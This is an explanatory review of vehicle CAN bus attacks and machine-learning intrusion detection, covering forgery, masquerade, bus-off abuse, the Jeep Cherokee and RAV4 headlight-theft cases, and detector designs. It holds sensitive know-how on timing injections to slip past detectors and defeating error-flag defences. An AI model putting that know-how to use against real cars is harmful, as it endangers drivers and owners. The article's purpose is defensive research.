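# Machine-learning intrusion detection on vehicle CAN buses and the safety of acting automatically on its alerts

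## How the CAN bus works and how its messages are forged

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units, or ECUs, each handling one or two functions such as the engine, anti-lock brakes, headlights or door locks. They exchange most of their control messages over the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, a shared pair of wires on which every ECU can read what the others send. The German supplier Bosch released CAN in 1986 to replace tangled point-to-point cabling, and the design later spread to industrial automation, aircraft and medical devices. It is still the standard network in cars for both critical and minor functions, according to Khandelwal and Shreejith (2026) in *Deep Defence on Wheels*, and a high-speed bus can carry more than 2,000 messages a second.

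CAN has no way of checking who sent a message. That mattered little while a car was a sealed system. Cars now have cellular modems, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and diagnostic sockets, and a person who takes over one ECU or reaches the wires can send messages that the rest of the car acts on. Researchers have responded with intrusion detection systems, many of them using machine learning, which monitor the traffic and raise an alert when something looks wrong. Some can also act on their own alerts by blocking, destroying or redirecting traffic. But every detector makes mistakes, and one that acts on a false alarm may destroy a genuine message to the brakes of a car at motorway speed. Whether automatic action is ever worth that risk depends on engineering details, starting with how a message gets from one ECU to the others.

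### Frames and arbitration

Devices on a CAN bus send data in frames. Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) defines a standard frame that starts with a single start bit and an 11-bit identifier, the CAN ID. The rest of the frame consists of a bit that distinguishes data from a request for data, a control field that gives the length of the data, zero to eight bytes of data, a 15-bit checksum with its closing bit, an acknowledgement field and seven end bits. An extended format has a 29-bit identifier. The data bytes, called the payload, carry signals, which are physical values such as wheel speed, each coded in an agreed group of bits. A standard frame with a full payload is 108 bits long, or slightly more with the padding bits that the sender adds to keep receivers synchronised. At 500 kilobits per second, a common rate in cars, it lasts a little over a fifth of a millisecond.

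A CAN ID identifies the content of a frame rather than its destination. One ID might stand for wheel speeds and another for brake pressure, and each ECU reads the IDs its software needs and ignores the rest. Nothing in the frame identifies the sender. Manufacturers normally assign each ID to a single ECU, but the hardware does not enforce the assignment. Bosch presented this design as an advantage because an engineer can add a node (any device on the bus) without changing the others. It also lets a thief's device join the bus and send frames just as the brake controller does. The checksum does not prevent forgery, because it is designed to catch electrical noise and any sender can compute it.

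Since all the ECUs share one channel, CAN needs a rule for the moment when two of them start sending together. The rule, called arbitration, rests on the electrical behaviour of the two bit values. A 0 is "dominant" and a 1 is "recessive": if one ECU sends a 0 while another sends a 1, everyone reads a 0. Each sender reads the bus back as it transmits, and one that sends a 1 but reads a 0 has lost and stops at once. Suppose a brake frame with ID 288 and a door frame with ID 304 start at the same instant (the numbers are invented):

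| Bit of the ID | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake frame, 288 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door frame, 304 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | stops | | | |
| Value on the bus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The brake and door IDs match for the first six bits. At the seventh, the door ECU sends a 1, reads a 0 and stops transmitting. The brake frame goes through undamaged, and the door ECU tries again when the bus is free. The lower ID always wins, so the ID also sets the priority, and designers give low IDs to urgent messages. An attacker can also give low IDs to useless messages so that they go first.

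### Errors, bus-off and gateways

Any CAN node can cancel a frame during transmission. Senders compare each bit they transmit with the bit they read back. Receivers check the checksum, the fixed parts of the frame and the padding rule. This rule requires a sender to insert a bit of the opposite value after five equal bits in a row. A node that finds a fault sends an error flag, normally six dominant bits in a row. These bits break the padding rule or corrupt a fixed part of the frame, so every other node also detects an error and discards the frame. The sender then retransmits it automatically. The flag and a short run of recessive bits after it make up an error frame.

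A faulty node could cancel other nodes' frames indefinitely, so each node counts its own errors. Its transmit error counter rises by 8 when it signals an error in a frame it is sending and falls by 1 after each frame it sends successfully, so the counter climbs over time if more than about one frame in nine fails. Above 127, the node becomes error-passive. It still sends and receives, but its error flags are recessive and no longer disturb other nodes' frames. Above 255, it enters the bus-off state and stops communicating. A node whose counter starts at zero reaches this state after 32 failed transmissions in a row. It may return, with its counters reset to zero, after 128 runs of 11 recessive bits have passed on the bus, which takes about 3 milliseconds on an idle 500 kbit/s bus.

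These rules are based on the assumption that a node whose frames keep failing is itself at fault. An attacker can therefore force a healthy ECU off the bus by repeatedly corrupting its frames. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic survey of 150 papers on CAN security, trace this attack from a theoretical proposal to versions that run on ordinary ECU hardware.

Most cars have more than one CAN bus. A gateway ECU passes messages between them and can filter what it passes, so its rules largely determine how far an intruder on one bus can reach into the others.

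### Fabrication, suspension and masquerade

Much of the literature classifies attacks using the scheme Cho and Shin set out in *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (2016). In a fabrication attack, the attacker adds forged frames while the genuine sender keeps transmitting. In a suspension attack, the attacker silences an ECU. In a masquerade attack, the attacker silences the genuine sender and then transmits forged frames under that sender's ID at its normal rate. Suspension needs only weak control of an ECU, enough to stop it transmitting, whereas fabrication needs strong control, enough to make an ECU send frames the attacker chooses.

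Fabrication takes several forms. Flooding fills the bus with high-priority frames so that other frames have to wait. Fuzzing sends many frames with random IDs and payloads. Targeted injection forges one particular message. In a replay attack, the intruder records genuine frames and sends them again later. *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection* (2024) classifies replay as fabrication. *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025), which reports work at the truck maker Scania, treats it as a separate mechanism that is often harder to detect because each replayed frame is an unaltered copy.

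Suppose an ECU broadcasts the car's speed, 100 km/h, every 20 milliseconds, and an intruder wants the other ECUs to read 20 km/h. *ATHENA* (2025) points out that a receiver keeps only the latest frame for a given ID, so the intruder's frame has to be the most recent one as much of the time as possible.

| Situation | Frames per second with the speed ID | What a receiver holds |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 | 100 km/h throughout |
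| Forged frames every 2 ms | 550 | 20 km/h about 95% of the time |
| One forged frame 1 ms after each genuine one | 100 | 20 km/h for 95% of the time |
| Masquerade | 50 | 20 km/h throughout |

The well-timed injection has the same effect as the crude one with a tenth of the forged frames. Both leave the genuine frames on the bus, so the receiver's value jumps between 100 and 20 fifty times a second. *can-train-and-test* (2023) calls this clash "confliction" and reports that it makes the rev counter flicker and the doors lock and unlock at random.

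Receivers differ in how they handle contradictory messages. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, sent false collision-avoidance commands to two cars. The brake ECU of a Toyota Prius acted on whichever message arrived more often, so flooding the bus was enough to apply the brakes. The brake ECU of a Jeep Cherokee detected the contradiction and switched off collision prevention. The Jeep's design was safer, and it was already an automatic response to suspected forgery, but it let anyone able to send contradictory frames disable collision prevention.

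To get past this kind of check, the two researchers first silenced the genuine sender, which *CASAD* (2019) describes as a switch from fabrication to masquerade. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026) calls such attacks timing-opaque because the ID and the rate are unchanged, so a detector has to examine payloads or the electrical signal. *CASAD* argues that masquerades are not stealthy at all, since they disturb either the timing of messages or the physical properties of the signal. The two positions are partly compatible. A detector that only counts frames per ID will find 50 a second both before and after the takeover, but silencing an ECU can still leave traces, such as a burst of errors or an unexpected diagnostic session, and the substitute has its own clock and voltages.

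Inconsistent terminology makes results hard to compare. The Scania paper treats spoofing as a kind of masquerade. *Evaluating lightweight unsupervised online IDS for masquerade attacks in CAN* (2024) uses "masquerade" only when the genuine sender has stopped transmitting, and "spoofing" when both are transmitting. The stricter usage is better because the two attacks differ by a factor of two or more in frame count, as the table above shows. A detector that catches every "masquerade" in which both senders transmit may only be counting frames.

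The scheme does not cover one further case, in which the intruder controls the ECU that legitimately produces the speed message. If that ECU sends false values, no frame has the wrong sender and nothing clashes. According to Serag and colleagues, the only way to detect this is to understand how the value relates to the rest of the vehicle, for instance by checking whether the reported speed agrees with engine speed and gear.

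### What an attacker controls

Papers on CAN security differ widely in how strong an attacker they assume, and often leave the assumption unstated. Serag and colleagues compared attackers by how they reach the bus, what equipment they use, and how deeply they control the ECU. These factors give twelve possible combinations, but depth of control accounts for nearly all the differences between them, which leaves three attacker models.

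| Model | What the attacker controls | Access needed | What this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-the-rules | The software of an ECU, with its CAN controller chip intact | Remote is enough | Read all frames; send complete frames with any ID and payload; flood, replay, impersonate; collide with another ECU's frames |
| Bit-banger | The work of the CAN controller as well | Remote, on many ordinary ECUs | Place single bits at any moment, including inside others' frames; hold the bus; ignore the error rules |
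| Down-to-earth | Everything down to the wires and voltages | Physical, usually with special equipment | Send non-standard voltages; turn a dominant bit into a recessive one |

Each model in the table includes the abilities of those above it. Judging a detector or a response requires knowing which attacker its designers assumed, because some defences look effective only against a weak one. For example, forcing an intruder's ECU into bus-off does not stop a bit-banger, who can ignore the error counters.

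Of the 107 papers in the survey that propose defences, 88 mainly protect the integrity of messages and 5 mainly protect their availability, meaning whether they arrive at all. The survey found no effective defence against the four families of availability attack that abuse the bus protocol itself, and all four are easy enough to repeat on other vehicles. It counted a defence as effective only if it prevented the attack at tolerable cost, so detection alone did not qualify. The gap still matters, because a missing brake message can be as bad as a false one.

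### Two cases: the Jeep and the headlights

Valasek and Miller's 2015 paper describes how they remotely took control of parts of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They got in through the radio, which had a cellular connection and was wired to both of the car's CAN buses. The radio could not send arbitrary CAN frames at first, so they replaced the firmware on the chip that linked it to the buses. They could then affect the steering, brakes and engine. In the survey's terms, they were by-the-rules attackers because they sent well-formed frames through an ordinary controller.

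Most ECUs ignored diagnostic commands when the car was moving faster than roughly 5 to 10 miles per hour. The steering attack needed such a command to silence the parking-assist module, so it worked only at low speed. The paper notes that an attacker who could forge the speed used in this check might bypass it.

The pair told Fiat Chrysler about their findings in stages from October 2014, and the company released a patch on 16 July 2015. A week later it filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2015) lists no complaints to the agency and one other event, the researchers' demonstration. It records that the cellular provider closed the open port on 22 July and that owners would receive the software update on a USB drive. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017)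 counts 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles (98.6%) as remedied after almost two years.

In the second case, described in *The CAN Injection attack* (Tindell, 2023), thieves stole the Toyota RAV4 of Ian Tabor, a car-security researcher. They removed a panel, reached the CAN wires at the headlight connector and attached a device built into the case of a Bluetooth speaker. The device sent the frames that normally come from the ECU that recognises the owner's key. Although sophisticated cryptography protected the radio link between key and car, the CAN message that reported the result to the rest of the car had no such protection. According to *Thieves Going Through Headlights to Steal Cars*, a gateway copied the false "key validated" message to the engine's network, and the engine control system switched off the immobiliser. Tabor later found such devices for sale on dark-web sites that listed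 car models from many manufacturers. He bought one, and Tindell helped to reverse engineer it.

The device was also a down-to-earth attacker in the survey's sense. Its modified transceiver, the part that drives the wires, could hold the bus recessive against other ECUs, which then accumulated errors and went bus-off. Some commercial security chips destroy forged frames by sending an error flag, and a device that overrides dominant bits can defeat this protection. Tindell sees only two remedies, a gateway that separates trusted wiring from exposed wiring, and cryptographic protection of the frames. Gateways fail once a thief reaches the trusted side, which in Tindell's view leaves only cryptography. Tindell's company offers such a scheme, but the argument about gateways doesn't depend on it.

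### Why authentication is hard to fit into eight bytes

The standard defense against forged messages is a message authentication code, a tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key and that any receiver with the key can check. Classic CAN has little room for one because each frame carries at most 64 bits of payload. Serag and colleagues report that AUTOSAR, the software standard that carmakers share, suggests a 24-bit tag, which leaves 40 bits for data. Tindell reports that AUTOSAR's SecOC scheme uses 32 bits for authentication and leaves 32 for data. The extra eight bits probably hold a freshness counter, which prevents an intruder from replaying an old frame with its valid tag.

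Adding a 24-bit authentication tag to CAN messages increases bus traffic considerably. A message that already uses all eight data bytes then needs two frames, and a one-byte message grows from 52 bits to 76 with the tag alone. The tag is still short by cryptographic standards, so a forger guessing at random succeeds once in 2^24 tries on average, or about 16.8 million. At 2,000 frames a second, that would take about two hours and twenty minutes, and a receiver that checks tags could detect every failed guess.

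Many ECUs also have too little processing power to compute an authentication tag for every message they send and receive. Researchers have tried sending the tag in a later frame, but then the receiver must either act before it can verify the message or wait for the tag. The newer CAN FD format allows payloads of up to 64 bytes, which leaves more room for a tag.

Authentication does not solve the problem of keys, which Serag and colleagues consider more fundamental. Sharing one key among a group of ECUs is efficient on a broadcast bus, but a single compromised member can then impersonate all the others. Separate keys for each pair of ECUs avoid this, but the sender may have to transmit the same message several times. Even with perfect keys, the speed ECU could still send false values with correct tags. Authentication would therefore greatly reduce what an intrusion detector has to catch, but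 the detector would still be needed.

### Detection and prevention

An intrusion detection system (IDS) reads the bus and raises alerts without changing the traffic, so a false alert adds a log entry or takes up an analyst's time. An intrusion prevention or response system acts on the alert, for instance by sending an error frame while the suspect frame is still being transmitted.

A detector has very little time to destroy a forged frame before receivers accept it. Under Bosch's rules, a receiver accepts a frame once the second-to-last bit of its end-of-frame field has passed without error. That point comes only 24 bits after the end of the payload, or about 48 microseconds at 500 kilobits per second. Khandelwal and Shreejith's detector, which they built in dedicated hardware for speed, takes 0.25 milliseconds per frame. It can keep up with 2,000 frames a second, but it finishes too late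 to destroy the frame it has just classified.

A fast enough detector can destroy a suspected frame with an error frame before transmission ends, but a false positive then destroys a genuine message. Khandelwal and Shreejith warn that an earlier design that answered suspected attacks this way could, with enough false positives, remove multiple genuine messages from the bus and cause a partial or total loss of critical functions. Each destroyed frame also adds 8 to the transmit error counter of the ECU that sent it.

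## What a detector can measure on the bus

A detector wired to the bus receives the same frames as every ECU. It can read each frame's ID, length and data bytes and record when the frame arrives. With extra hardware it can also sample the voltage on the wires. None of this data explicitly identifies the sender, so the detector has to infer forgery from something the forger gets wrong. The easiest thing to check is the time between frames.

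### Intervals between frames

Most CAN messages repeat on a fixed schedule. In traffic logged from a 2010 Toyota Camry, Cho and Shin found 42 kinds of message, of which 39 came at regular intervals between 10 milliseconds and 5 seconds. In a Dodge Ram pickup, all 55 were regular. A detector can learn the cycle time of each message ID from clean traffic, measure the gap between each frame and the last one with the same ID, and raise an alert when the gap does not match the learned cycle time.

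Pollicino, Stabili and Marchetti (2023), in *Performance comparison of timing-based anomaly detectors for Controller Area Network*, set out the exact rules of eight published timing detectors. Two of them share the simplest rule, which raises an alert when the gap is less than half the cycle time. Take a message that an ECU sends every 10 ms, and let an attacker interfere with it (the figures ignore small delays on the bus):

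| Situation | Gaps between frames with this ID, in ms | Frames the half-cycle rule flags |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10, 10, 10, 10 | None |
| One forged frame 1 ms after each genuine one | 1, 9, 1, 9 | The forged ones |
| One forged frame 7 ms after each genuine one | 7, 3, 7, 3 | The genuine ones |
| Forged frames every 2 ms | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | All, including the genuine ones |
| Genuine sender silenced | No frames | None |
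| Masquerade at the normal rate | 10, 10, 10, 10 | None |

The rule detects every attack in which both senders transmit. However, when the forged frame comes 7 ms after the genuine one, it flags the wrong frame, because it attributes the gap between two frames to the later one. This hardly matters for a system that only logs alerts, but a system that destroyed each flagged frame would remove the genuine message and let the forged one through. In the oldest of the eight designs, an ECU that receives a frame early holds it until the due time, and if another frame with the same ID arrives in the meantime, it processes neither. The ECU therefore doesn't have to choose between them, but it has no fresh value for as long as the attack lasts.

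Detecting missing messages requires a separate rule. One of the eight detectors treats a message as missing after a set number of cycles pass without it.

Real gaps also vary because a frame has to wait while the bus is busy, so every rule needs some tolerance. One detector allows a deviation of 15% of the cycle time plus the largest deviation it saw in training, and raises an alert only after three bad gaps in a row. That should suppress many false alarms, but it should also miss the forged frame that follows 1 ms behind each genuine one. Every second gap is then 9 ms, which is within tolerance, so there are never three bad gaps in a row. This attack is realistic. The ROAD dataset, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded from a real car on a rolling road, contains forged frames timed this way, as Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues explain in *AI-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems (IDS)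 on the ROAD Dataset* (2024).

Some detectors fit a bell curve to the gaps instead of using a fixed fraction, so their training data need to be cleaned of outliers. *Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark* (2021) therefore compares results with and without outliers. Suppose 999 gaps lie within a fraction of a millisecond of 10 ms and one, perhaps from a pause in the recording, lasts 100 ms. That one gap raises the standard deviation to about 2.8 ms, and a detector that tolerates three standard deviations would accept any gap from roughly 1.5 to 18.6 ms.

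Timing rules don't help with messages that have no cycle, such as a command that an ECU sends only when someone presses a button. They also fail against masquerade, for the reason in the table's last row. Cho and Shin replicated a perfectly timed takeover on a 2013 Honda Accord by making their monitor read one ECU's 20 ms message as if it carried the ID of another ECU's message. The distribution of gaps between messages was the same before and after. On their bench prototype, the first forged frame arrived 51.04 ms after the last genuine one instead of 50 ms. A strict threshold might catch that one gap, but a busy bus can cause the same delay, and later frames arrive at the normal interval.

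### The order of IDs

Many CAN messages repeat on fixed cycles, so their IDs tend to follow one another in regular patterns. A detector can count how often each ID follows another in a window of traffic and compare the counts with those from normal driving. An injected frame creates sequences that are rare or absent in normal traffic, and silencing an ECU removes some of the usual ones. A masquerade attack that sends each forged frame in the genuine frame's place in the cycle does not change the order.

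Recent work therefore combines order with other evidence. Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed (2026), in *Phantom of the Masquerade*, turn each window into a graph whose nodes are IDs and whose links record which ID followed which. They attach statistics of the decoded signals to each node, and a neural network labels the whole window. On five kinds of masquerade attack in ROAD, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.831 to 0.999. This area is the probability that the detector scores a random attack window above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. An earlier graph method scored 0.13 to 0.36 lower on the same windows.

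Detection was almost perfect when the attack moved a signal far from its true value on a frequent ID, and weaker when it changed a single bit or hit a rarely sent ID. This pattern suggests that detection depends largely on the signal statistics, since changing a payload does not change the order of the IDs.

### The sender's clock

In a masquerade, messages come from a different piece of hardware, which can change their timing. Each ECU times its messages with its own quartz crystal, and no two crystals run at exactly the same speed. The difference in speed from a reference clock is called clock skew and is measured in parts per million (ppm). An ECU whose clock runs 100 ppm slow sends its 10 ms message every 10.001 ms. The extra microsecond is too small to see in a single gap, but after 1,000 seconds the message is 0.1 seconds behind.

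Cho and Shin's detector collects the frames of one ID in batches of 20. From the first frame of the batch and the average gap in the previous batch, it predicts when the other frames should arrive, and it averages the differences between prediction and arrival. It adds the size of each average to a running total. Plotted against time, the total is close to a straight line, and the slope is the estimated skew:

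accumulated offset = skew × elapsed time + error

While the same ECU keeps sending, the errors scatter around a stable mean. When another takes over, the slope changes and the errors drift to one side. The detector picks up the drift with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For each new error it updates

L = max(0, L + (error − mean) / standard deviation − 5)

and raises an alert when L exceeds 5. A mirror-image sum catches drift in the other direction. Subtracting 5 each time lets the sum fall back to zero in normal operation, so only a large or persistent shift builds up.

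On the Honda, two messages from one ECU both had a skew of 78.4 ppm, and two from another both had 199.8 ppm. The method caught the simulated takeover that the gaps had not revealed. In a test, it detected all 300 well-timed masquerades with a false positive rate of 0.055%. A further check relies on the small timing fluctuations of two messages from the same ECU rising and falling together (a correlation of 0.92 on the Honda, against almost zero for messages from different ECUs). Adding this check eliminated the false positives in the test, which used 30 minutes of traffic.

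Sagong, Ying and colleagues (2017), in *Cloaking the Clock*, found a flaw in the clock-skew estimate. Using the same Camry data, they got a skew of about 273 ppm for one message with batches of 20 and about 151 ppm with batches of 30, although batch size cannot affect a crystal's speed. They traced the inconsistency to the formula, which adds up the absolute values of the offsets, so random jitter probably accumulates along with the real drift. With signed offsets, the estimates varied by about 1 ppm or less across batch sizes. The corrected figures also suggested that four messages Cho and Shin had assigned to two ECUs came from a single ECU.

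The published skews are therefore weak evidence of which ECU sent a message, though a sudden change in the estimate can still reveal a takeover. Skew also shifts as the hardware warms up, and the method works only on periodic messages. More seriously, a detector estimates skew from arrival times, which the sender controls, so a careful attacker can imitate another ECU's clock.

### The sender's voltage

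Voltage is harder for remote software to change. To send a dominant bit, an ECU drives the two wires about 2 volts apart. The exact level and the shape of the edges between bits differ between ECUs, because components vary and each ECU connects at a different point on the cable. *Viden* (2017) found distinct voltage profiles for the ECUs of a Honda Accord and a Chevrolet Trax.

One such detector, Scission, is described in *On the Robustness of Signal Characteristic-Based Sender Identification* (Kneib, Schell and Huth, 2019). It samples the voltage while the data bytes are on the wire and sorts the samples into rising edges, steady dominant levels and falling edges. A simple statistical classifier uses features of these samples to estimate the probability that each ECU sent the frame. The detector also stores which ECU owns each ID. If the owner's probability is above 0.2, the frame passes.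 If it is below 0.2 and another ECU's is above 0.8, the detector reports an intrusion. It marks any other frame as suspicious. Because Scission needs only a single frame, it also covers messages that are not sent periodically, but it requires sampling hardware that timing detectors do not.

Reported accuracy is high. Foruhandeh and Man's system, SIMPLE, had a rate of 0.8985% for both missed attacks and false alarms in a vehicle when tuned to make the two rates equal. *vProfile* reached precision and recall above 99.99% on two production vehicles. Keeping a fingerprint valid for the life of a car is harder than reaching this accuracy.

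Kneib and colleagues recorded more than 80,000 frames from a Fiat 500 with six ECUs on the bus, in summer and winter, at temperatures from 0 to 36°C. The voltages drifted gradually during each trip and jumped after the car had stood still. In a climate chamber, test boards gave lower voltages as they grew hotter, but the amount varied between boards, which makes a general temperature correction difficult. The largest change, up to 3.69%, came after a 19-week gap during which a garage had replaced the battery and radiator fan. A classifier trained once, on 200 frames per ECU, identified the right sender for 91.23% of frames and detected 76.83% of forged ones. When the researchers let it update itself, the figures rose to 99.98% and 99.74%, with no false positives. They made the forgeries by changing IDs in the recordings, so every forged frame came from an ECU the classifier had been trained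 on. The experiment therefore did not test detection of an added device, such as one a thief connects to the headlight wires.

Updating is risky because the detector has to learn from live traffic. If an attacker's frames get into the updates, it gradually learns the attacker's voltage as the owner's and eventually accepts the forged frames. Kneib and colleagues update only on frames that the classifier already identifies with high confidence. This works while the drift is slow, but after the repair too few frames reached that level. Their solution was to have each ECU briefly send 16 authenticated frames, which would raise the load on a busy bus by about 2 percentage points for one second. A workshop could also retrain the detector after a repair. Both options are practical, but the first requires a secret key in every ECU, and voltage fingerprinting is used largely because authentication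 is difficult on CAN.

Measuring at two points on the cable may reduce the need for updates. The derivation in *Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting* (2021) shows that the ratio of the two readings depends on the sender's position along the wire, not on the voltage it delivers. A weak battery would lower both readings without changing the ratio.

### False values from the right ECU

When an attacker controls the ECU that legitimately sends a message, the message's timing, order, clock and voltage all look normal, so a detector can use only the content.

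Payload bytes are hard to judge without the manufacturer's signal database, which is normally secret. A detector can still learn which bytes never change, what range the others cover and how many bits flip from one frame to the next. These checks catch fuzzing and crude forgeries. The number of flipped bits is a poor measure of how much a value has changed, because going from 127 to 128 flips eight bits, while going from 0 to 128 flips one. A replayed payload passes any check that looks at one frame at a time.

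With the database, a detector can decode the signals and test them against physics. Heavy trucks are a convenient case because their standard, SAE J1939, publishes the layout of many messages. Jichici, Berdich and colleagues, in *Control System Level Intrusion Detection on J1939 Heavy-Duty Vehicle Buses*, simulated a truck in which the engine ECU reports road speed and the transmission ECU reports how fast the shaft turns. The shaft speed n, in revolutions per minute, predicts the road speed in km/h:

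v = 3.6 × 0.151 × (2π / 60) × n

At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the truck should be travelling at about 85 km/h. The detector subtracts a small allowance from each difference between reported and predicted speed and keeps a running sum of the results, which it never lets fall below zero. It raises an alert when the sum exceeds a threshold, which was 2 km/h for speed. With an allowance of, say, 0.5 km/h, a report that is 10 km/h wrong triggers an alert on the first frame, and one that is 0.7 km/h wrong triggers it on the eleventh. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, but then the false speed is too close to the true one to do much harm.

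One study compared a physical model with three standard learned classifiers on false engine speeds. When the attacker added a small constant error or a slowly growing one, the classifiers missed more than 98% of the forged frames. Two of them missed every frame with a constant error and still scored over 82% for accuracy, because most frames were genuine. The physical model was nearly perfect for road speed and trip distance. For engine speed and torque, which it predicted from rough lookup tables, it missed up to 20% of forged frames. On a simulated drive of more than an hour, almost all its false alarms came from gear shifts. The comparison somewhat favours the physical model, since the classifiers had only about 200 frames to learn from, and all the tests were simulated.

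A physical check can fail if an attacker controls all the signals it compares. In this truck the engine ECU sends both road speed and trip distance, so an attacker who controls it can falsify the two consistently and pass any test that compares them. Shaft speed comes from another ECU, so it would reveal the falsification unless the attacker controlled that ECU too. Some messages have no physical counterpart. In the RAV4 theft, no sensor on the car could have shown whether the "key validated" message was true. Serag and colleagues regard fully modelling a vehicle's behaviour as an unsolved problem with many variables.

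### When a simple rule is enough

Jichici and colleagues point out that two simple checks catch most of the attacks researchers usually test. A list of permitted IDs catches fuzzing with random IDs and floods that use an unknown one, and a check on each ID's rate catches replays and other added frames. A learned model adds little where the correct value is known in advance, as with an ID, a message length or a cycle time. The rules also need less computation, and an engineer can see why one of them fired.

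Learning is more useful where normal behaviour is regular but nobody has written it down, as with payloads that have no database, the order of IDs or each ECU's voltage. Where the manufacturer knows the equations, the truck results favour using them. Jichici and colleagues add a practical reason, which is that training recordings usually cover minutes or hours of driving, while a vehicle spends years on the road and passes through states that no recording contains.

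## Training a model to recognise forged messages

Engineers train a detector on recorded traffic, and the contents of the recording largely determine what it can detect. In supervised training, the recording includes attacks, and the model learns from labelled frames to tell forged ones from genuine ones. In anomaly training, the recording holds only normal traffic, and the model learns to score how far new traffic departs from it. A supervised model does well on the kinds of attack in its training data but often misses others. An anomaly model can catch attacks that have never been recorded, but it also raises alerts on harmless driving that is missing from its training data.

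In both cases, a program splits the log into inputs, each a single frame or a window of consecutive frames, and converts them to numbers. The model then gives each input a score, and the detector raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold.

### Training on labelled attacks

*CANGuard* (Sajib, Mia and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical supervised procedure. Its log contains about 1.4 million frames in six classes: normal traffic, flooding, and forged messages about the accelerator, engine speed, road speed and steering wheel.

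1. They delete duplicate rows and drop the CAN ID, so the model works from the data bytes alone.
2. They slide a window along the log one frame at a time and give each window the label of its last frame.
3. They add artificial examples of the rarer attacks, blended from real ones, and weight the classes. An error on a class that makes up 1% of the data counts 100 times.
4. They rescale each byte by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
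5. They train a neural network with six outputs, which are probabilities that add up to 1. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one window is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. A p of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a p of 0.01 costs 4.6.
6. On new traffic, the detector reports the class with the highest probability.

The finished network, which combines three kinds of layer, reached 99.89% accuracy. A version with only one kind reached 99.33%, so the high accuracy is probably due more to easy data than to the network's design. Deleting duplicates is also questionable for CAN, because a parked car repeats the same values for minutes, and without those repeats the windows no longer show the traffic in the order the bus carried it.

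Later papers still use the supervised detector from *In-vehicle network intrusion detection using deep convolutional neural network* as a baseline. Song, Woo and Kim (2020) designed it to work without hand-picked features. The detector takes the IDs of 29 consecutive frames, writes each one as 29 bits (the length of an extended ID) and stacks them into a 29 × 29 grid of zeros and ones. A convolutional network slides small filters across the grid, as it would across a black-and-white image, and learns which local patterns help it detect attacks. A flood of frames with ID 0, for example, shows up as many rows of zeros. In training, a grid counts as an attack if any of its 29 frames is forged. The network is a cut-down version of Inception-ResNet, which sorts colour photographs into 1,000 classes. The smaller version has two classes, 18% of the original's parameters and 2% of its memory use.

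Guerra and colleagues rebuilt this detector and measured its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that cause an alert). On the recordings Song and colleagues had used, F1 was 0.998 or higher for every attack. On the more realistic ROAD dataset it averaged 0.65. Part of the drop came from cutting the traffic into separate grids, since an attack pattern can fall across the boundary between two grids. Moving the window one frame at a time, so that the grids overlapped, raised the average to 0.75, but F1 on ROAD's fuzzing attack fell from 0.24 to 0.18. The forged frames in that attack had every data byte at its maximum, which a one-line rule would catch, but the network's input includes only the IDs.

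Labels can also require a distinction that a model cannot make. ROAD's masquerade recordings are its fabrication recordings with the genuine frames deleted, so the forged frames are the same in both. Guerra and colleagues tested whether several models that read one frame at a time could tell these two classes apart. On the attack that falsified wheel speeds, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) had a recall of 100% and a precision of 51% for fabrication, and scored zero for masquerade. One would expect these scores if the model found nearly all the forged frames and labelled them all fabrication. The low scores on these classes are therefore weak evidence about whether the model could raise a useful alert.

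### Why supervised models miss new attacks

A supervised model can learn any difference between the labelled groups, and the easiest one to learn is often an artefact of how the attack was staged. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) lists the common artefacts: IDs that never occur in normal traffic, data bytes that stay frozen, and unusual message lengths. Detectors that rely on them are nearly perfect on public recordings but become unreliable when an attacker reuses normal IDs.

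Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *CANMentor* how much detection depends on the training examples. They split the ROAD windows unevenly among five simulated vehicles and trained a small network for each. One vehicle received just two windows of the attack that forges the engine's coolant temperature. Its network had a class for this attack but detected only 0.6% of the windows that contained it.

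The same researchers trained three larger networks on normal and fuzzing windows from the Car-Hacking dataset, which Song and colleagues had used, and tested them on the same two classes in ROAD. Each network put every ROAD window into a single class. The Car-Hacking attacker sent random IDs with random payloads, while the ROAD attacker cycled through the IDs with a fixed payload, so there is little reason to expect a network trained on one kind of fuzzing to recognise the other.

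Guerra and colleagues got much better results on ROAD by training a separate yes-or-no model for each attack. The LSTM models (described below) had an F1 of at least 0.997 on every attack. A car using this approach would have to run a dozen models at once, and none of them would cover an attack left out of training.

### Predicting the next message

Anomaly training needs no attack labels because the model's output is compared with the recorded traffic itself. The model either predicts the next message or compresses and rebuilds the current ones, and the size of its error is the score. Engineers fit the model to one part of the normal recording, use a second part to decide when to stop training, and set the threshold on a third, called the calibration set, which the model has not learned from.

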